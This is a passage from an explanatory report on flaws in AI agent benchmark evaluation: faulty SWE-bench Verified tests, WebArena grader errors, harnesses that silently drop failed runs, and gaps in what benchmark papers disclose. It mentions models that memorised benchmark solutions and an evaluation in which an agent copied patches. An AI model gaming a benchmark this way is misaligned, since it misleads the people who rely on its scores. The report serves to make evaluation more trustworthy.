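In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the opposite error, tests that reject correct patches. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

- In 49 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task from the code checker pylint can be passed only by creating a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions.
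- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for behavior the issue didn't describe. One SymPy repair had fixed three separate bugs, but the agent received a description of only one of them.
- Another 7 tasks had other faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500. The 362 tasks OpenAI didn't choose may have flawed tests too, but the flaws are probably of the kind Yu and colleagues found, which let wrong patches pass and so don't show up among a model's failures.

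If the 82 tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6%. The top score on Vals AI's page in September 2026 was 97.0%, which means 15 failures. If Vals AI used the original tests, that agent must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks. OpenAI describes such tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so some of these passes may have been lucky guesses. But it also found evidence that models have memorized solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added it in about version 4.1.

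These faults, like the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, affect both OpenAI's and Epoch AI's runs, so they probably explain little of the 6-to-9-point gaps between their scores.

### WebArena and its revised version

WebArena has 812 tasks on six websites that evaluators host themselves, including a shop, a forum and a copy of Wikipedia. This avoids the changing pages that make WebVoyager hard to repeat, but WebArena's grader still makes mistakes. ddkang describes a task that asked how long a route would take, where the grader accepted the agent's answer of "45 + 8 minutes" although the correct answer was 63 minutes. ddkang estimates that such errors shift WebArena scores by 1.6 to 5.2 points, and that scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, were 28 points too low because its grader relied on outdated versions of websites.

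According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), the developers of WebArena Verified, a revised release of WebArena, checked the tasks and reference answers, replaced the graders with deterministic ones, and put the data under version control. A deterministic grader always returns the same result for the same record, so it removes one source of disagreement between evaluators.

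A consistent grader can still misjudge an unusual agent. WebArena Verified grades some tasks by the requests that the browser sends to the website. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, an agent that can work through a site's programming interface instead of a browser. Baya can publish the requested forum post without sending the browser request that the grader checks for. To test Baya fairly, the paper combined the revised tasks with graders that check the outcome, and limited its main comparison to 581 tasks.

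*Web$hell* (2026) used the revised benchmark's own grader but ran only 789 of the 812 tasks, because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 could not be downloaded. *Surfer 2* (2025) used the original WebArena and included a majority vote among five GPT-4.1 judges in its grading. All three papers disclose these details, but a table listing their results under "WebArena" would compare different tests. Scoring the same rollouts with both the old and new graders would show how much the change of grader affects the results.

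*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) had people review failed runs on a 165-task version of WebArena. Most of GPT-5.5's 102 failures in the strongest setup involved faults such as scrolling in loops, stopping early or leaving a task half done, so an overly strict grader doesn't explain most of them. But reviewing only failed runs, as Browser Use did with its WebVoyager attempts, can raise a score but not lower it, because it misses answers the grader wrongly accepted, such as "45 + 8 minutes".

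### What evaluation software leaves out

Readers can adjust for a grading rule only if they know what it is. Masters and colleagues read the code of 50 evaluation and training repositories as of April 2026 and scored each from 0 to 3 on how it handled failed runs. None scored 0, which required reporting failed runs beside the headline result. Nine recorded the failures somewhere else, 31 dropped them without a visible count, and 11 let them change the headline score without any sign. These counts total 51 because two parts of one repository received different scores.

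When a task hits an error, the original WebArena program logs it, continues to the next task, and averages over only the tasks that finished. FastChat, which uses a language model to score chatbots, discards an answer if it cannot find a rating in the judge's reply. The average could therefore leave out some of a model's worst answers, if the judge's replies to them contain no readable rating.

Masters and colleagues also traced how a container timeout during a SWE-bench task could produce three different results, though they only read the code and did not test it. The official harness counts the task as a failure. SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent can leave it out of the submission, which makes the denominator smaller. A training library called verifiers retries part of the process and might recover.

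The audit does not show how common the problem is across all evaluation software, because the researchers chose the repositories deliberately and 15 of them are frameworks for training models. It also covers only what the software reports automatically, and an evaluator can still count the failures and publish the number.

### The audit of twelve benchmark papers

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi asked how much benchmark papers disclose about their own evaluations. For each paper they scored five kinds of information:

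- **Identity:** the benchmark's version, the tasks used and the version of the grader.
- **Harness:** the scaffold, prompt, tools, limits and environment image. This is a broader use of the word than in the rest of this discussion.
- **Inference settings:** the model, sampling method, number of attempts and date.
- **Cost:** tokens, time or money.
- **Failures:** a count of each type of failure.

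Each item received 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none, and a paper's score was the average of its items. The original SWE-bench paper received 0.5 each for identity and inference settings and 0 for the other three items, for a score of 0.20. Eight agent-benchmark papers averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four papers on static benchmarks, where a model answers questions without acting in an environment.

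In Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's figures, the harness item raises the agent papers' overall mean. The agent papers averaged 0.44 on that item, and removing it would lower their mean to 0.36. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest instead that the item pulls the agent papers down, since it doesn't apply to static benchmarks. The difference between the groups comes from the other items. The agent papers averaged 0 on cost, compared with 0.50 for the static ones, and they also scored lower on identity and failures.

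One auditor scored every paper in a single pass, and Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that another person might reasonably change two or three scores. AgentBench's identity score also differs between their text and their table, at 0.5 in one and 1.0 in the other. Using 0.5 would lower the agent papers' mean from 0.38 to 0.36. Changing three scores by half a point would move the agent mean by about 0.04 or the static mean by about 0.09, so neither change could close the 0.28 gap between the two means.

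The choice of papers is a more important limit. The audit covered only twelve papers, which introduced the benchmarks, and not the later announcements in which developers report their scores. An audit of those announcements would have given credit for OpenAI's list of 23 omitted tasks and Anthropic's description of its selection procedure, but none for GPT-5.2's scaffold, which was not described. A low audit score also doesn't mean the results are wrong, since the auditor found omissions but no false statements.

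### What each remedy can detect

The available remedies catch different errors, so a benchmark may need more than one.

| Remedy | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published patches or answers | Grading errors and missing submissions | Copied solutions and discarded runs |
| Published rollouts | The above errors, copied solutions and failed tool calls | Discarded runs and memorised solutions |
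| Pinned environment image | Leaks in the image and changes between runs | Faults in the model's service, scaffold or grader |
| Standard form listing the settings | Scores that are not comparable | False entries |
| Rerun by the benchmark's maintainers | Results that others cannot reproduce | Faults in the maintainers' own setup |

Yu and colleagues used published patches to find grading errors, but they had to leave out agents whose developers hadn't published any. Finding the leak in IQuest-Coder's evaluation required the rollouts, since a copied patch looks the same as an original one. Masters and colleagues propose publishing each rollout with a "rollout card" that gives the scoring rule and lists anything the score leaves out. Researchers could then apply a different rule without rerunning the agent.

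None of the eight agent-benchmark papers pinned its environment image with an exact fingerprint. Publishing build instructions is less precise, because rebuilding the image later can produce a different one. Even pinning the image doesn't control what the agent downloads during the task, and these downloads caused some of the faults in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote a standard form for reporting evaluation settings. They also wrote patches of about 30 lines that make two scaffolds fill it in automatically. A leaderboard could require the form and group entries with the same setup. Their checking program finds missing fields, but it would accept a temperature of 999, so a complete form can still contain wrong information.

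Reruns are the strongest check on the score itself. At the time of Aleithan and colleagues' 2024 study, several of the top SWE-bench entries were closed commercial tools or lacked the SWE-bench team's confirmation that the result was reproducible. The "Verified" in "SWE-bench Verified" means that people screened the tasks, and a score on it may still be entirely self-reported.

A rerun may not reveal that a developer published only its best result. At the noise level that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, the best of ten runs is only about 2.3 points too high on average. A single run would be at least that much too high about one time in 16, so even many reruns could not prove that the developer had selected the result, but they would give a better estimate to replace it. Maintainers can also repeat an error in their own software, as HAL could have done with the tau-bench agent whose examples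 included test tasks.

### Cost, trade secrets and leaked tasks

Reruns are expensive. At HAL's average cost of about $1.84 per rollout, rerunning 500 tasks once would cost about $920. The strongest models can cost far more to run. GPT-6 Astra's run on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort cost $26,098. A leaderboard could reserve reruns for entries near the top or ask the developer to pay, though academic groups would find a fee harder to afford.

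Publishing and rescoring existing outputs is much cheaper. The rollout records that Masters and colleagues released for tau-bench take up about 91 kilobytes per run. Even at 4 megabytes per run, the size of their largest example, 500 runs would need about 2 gigabytes. Yu and colleagues spent an average of $1.60 per task generating new tests, which would come to about $800 for a 500-task benchmark. They could then use the tests on every published patch.

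Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. A full rollout can contain a company's prompts, tools and methods, which competitors could copy. A rollout card may omit such material if it states what is missing and why, but the omissions limit what outsiders can check. If a developer removes only the system prompt, outsiders can still check the commands to see whether the agent read a later fix, but without the commands they have little more than the patch. A developer could give the complete record only to the maintainers, but readers would then have to rely on the maintainers' judgment.

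Published rollouts can also spoil the benchmark by ending up in training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about SWE-bench Verified tasks for up to 15 turns each, and all three reproduced details of some tasks or fixes. Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact change for one Django task from little more than its ID. Successful rollouts may be more useful for training than the fixes because they show each step. The OpenSWE team trained its models on such rollouts.

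OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that help developers find and remove the files containing them from training data. HAL encrypts its rollouts for the same reason. These measures help prevent accidental copying but don't stop a company from deliberately training on the files. Publishing rollouts for SWE-bench Verified probably does little additional harm, since its fixes have been on GitHub for years. Publishing them for a private set such as SWE-bench Pro's would remove the main reason for keeping the set private, so the maintainers have to run the agents and keep the records themselves. They can still publish how many attempts crashed or produced no patch and how the score counts them, because those numbers reveal nothing about the tasks.
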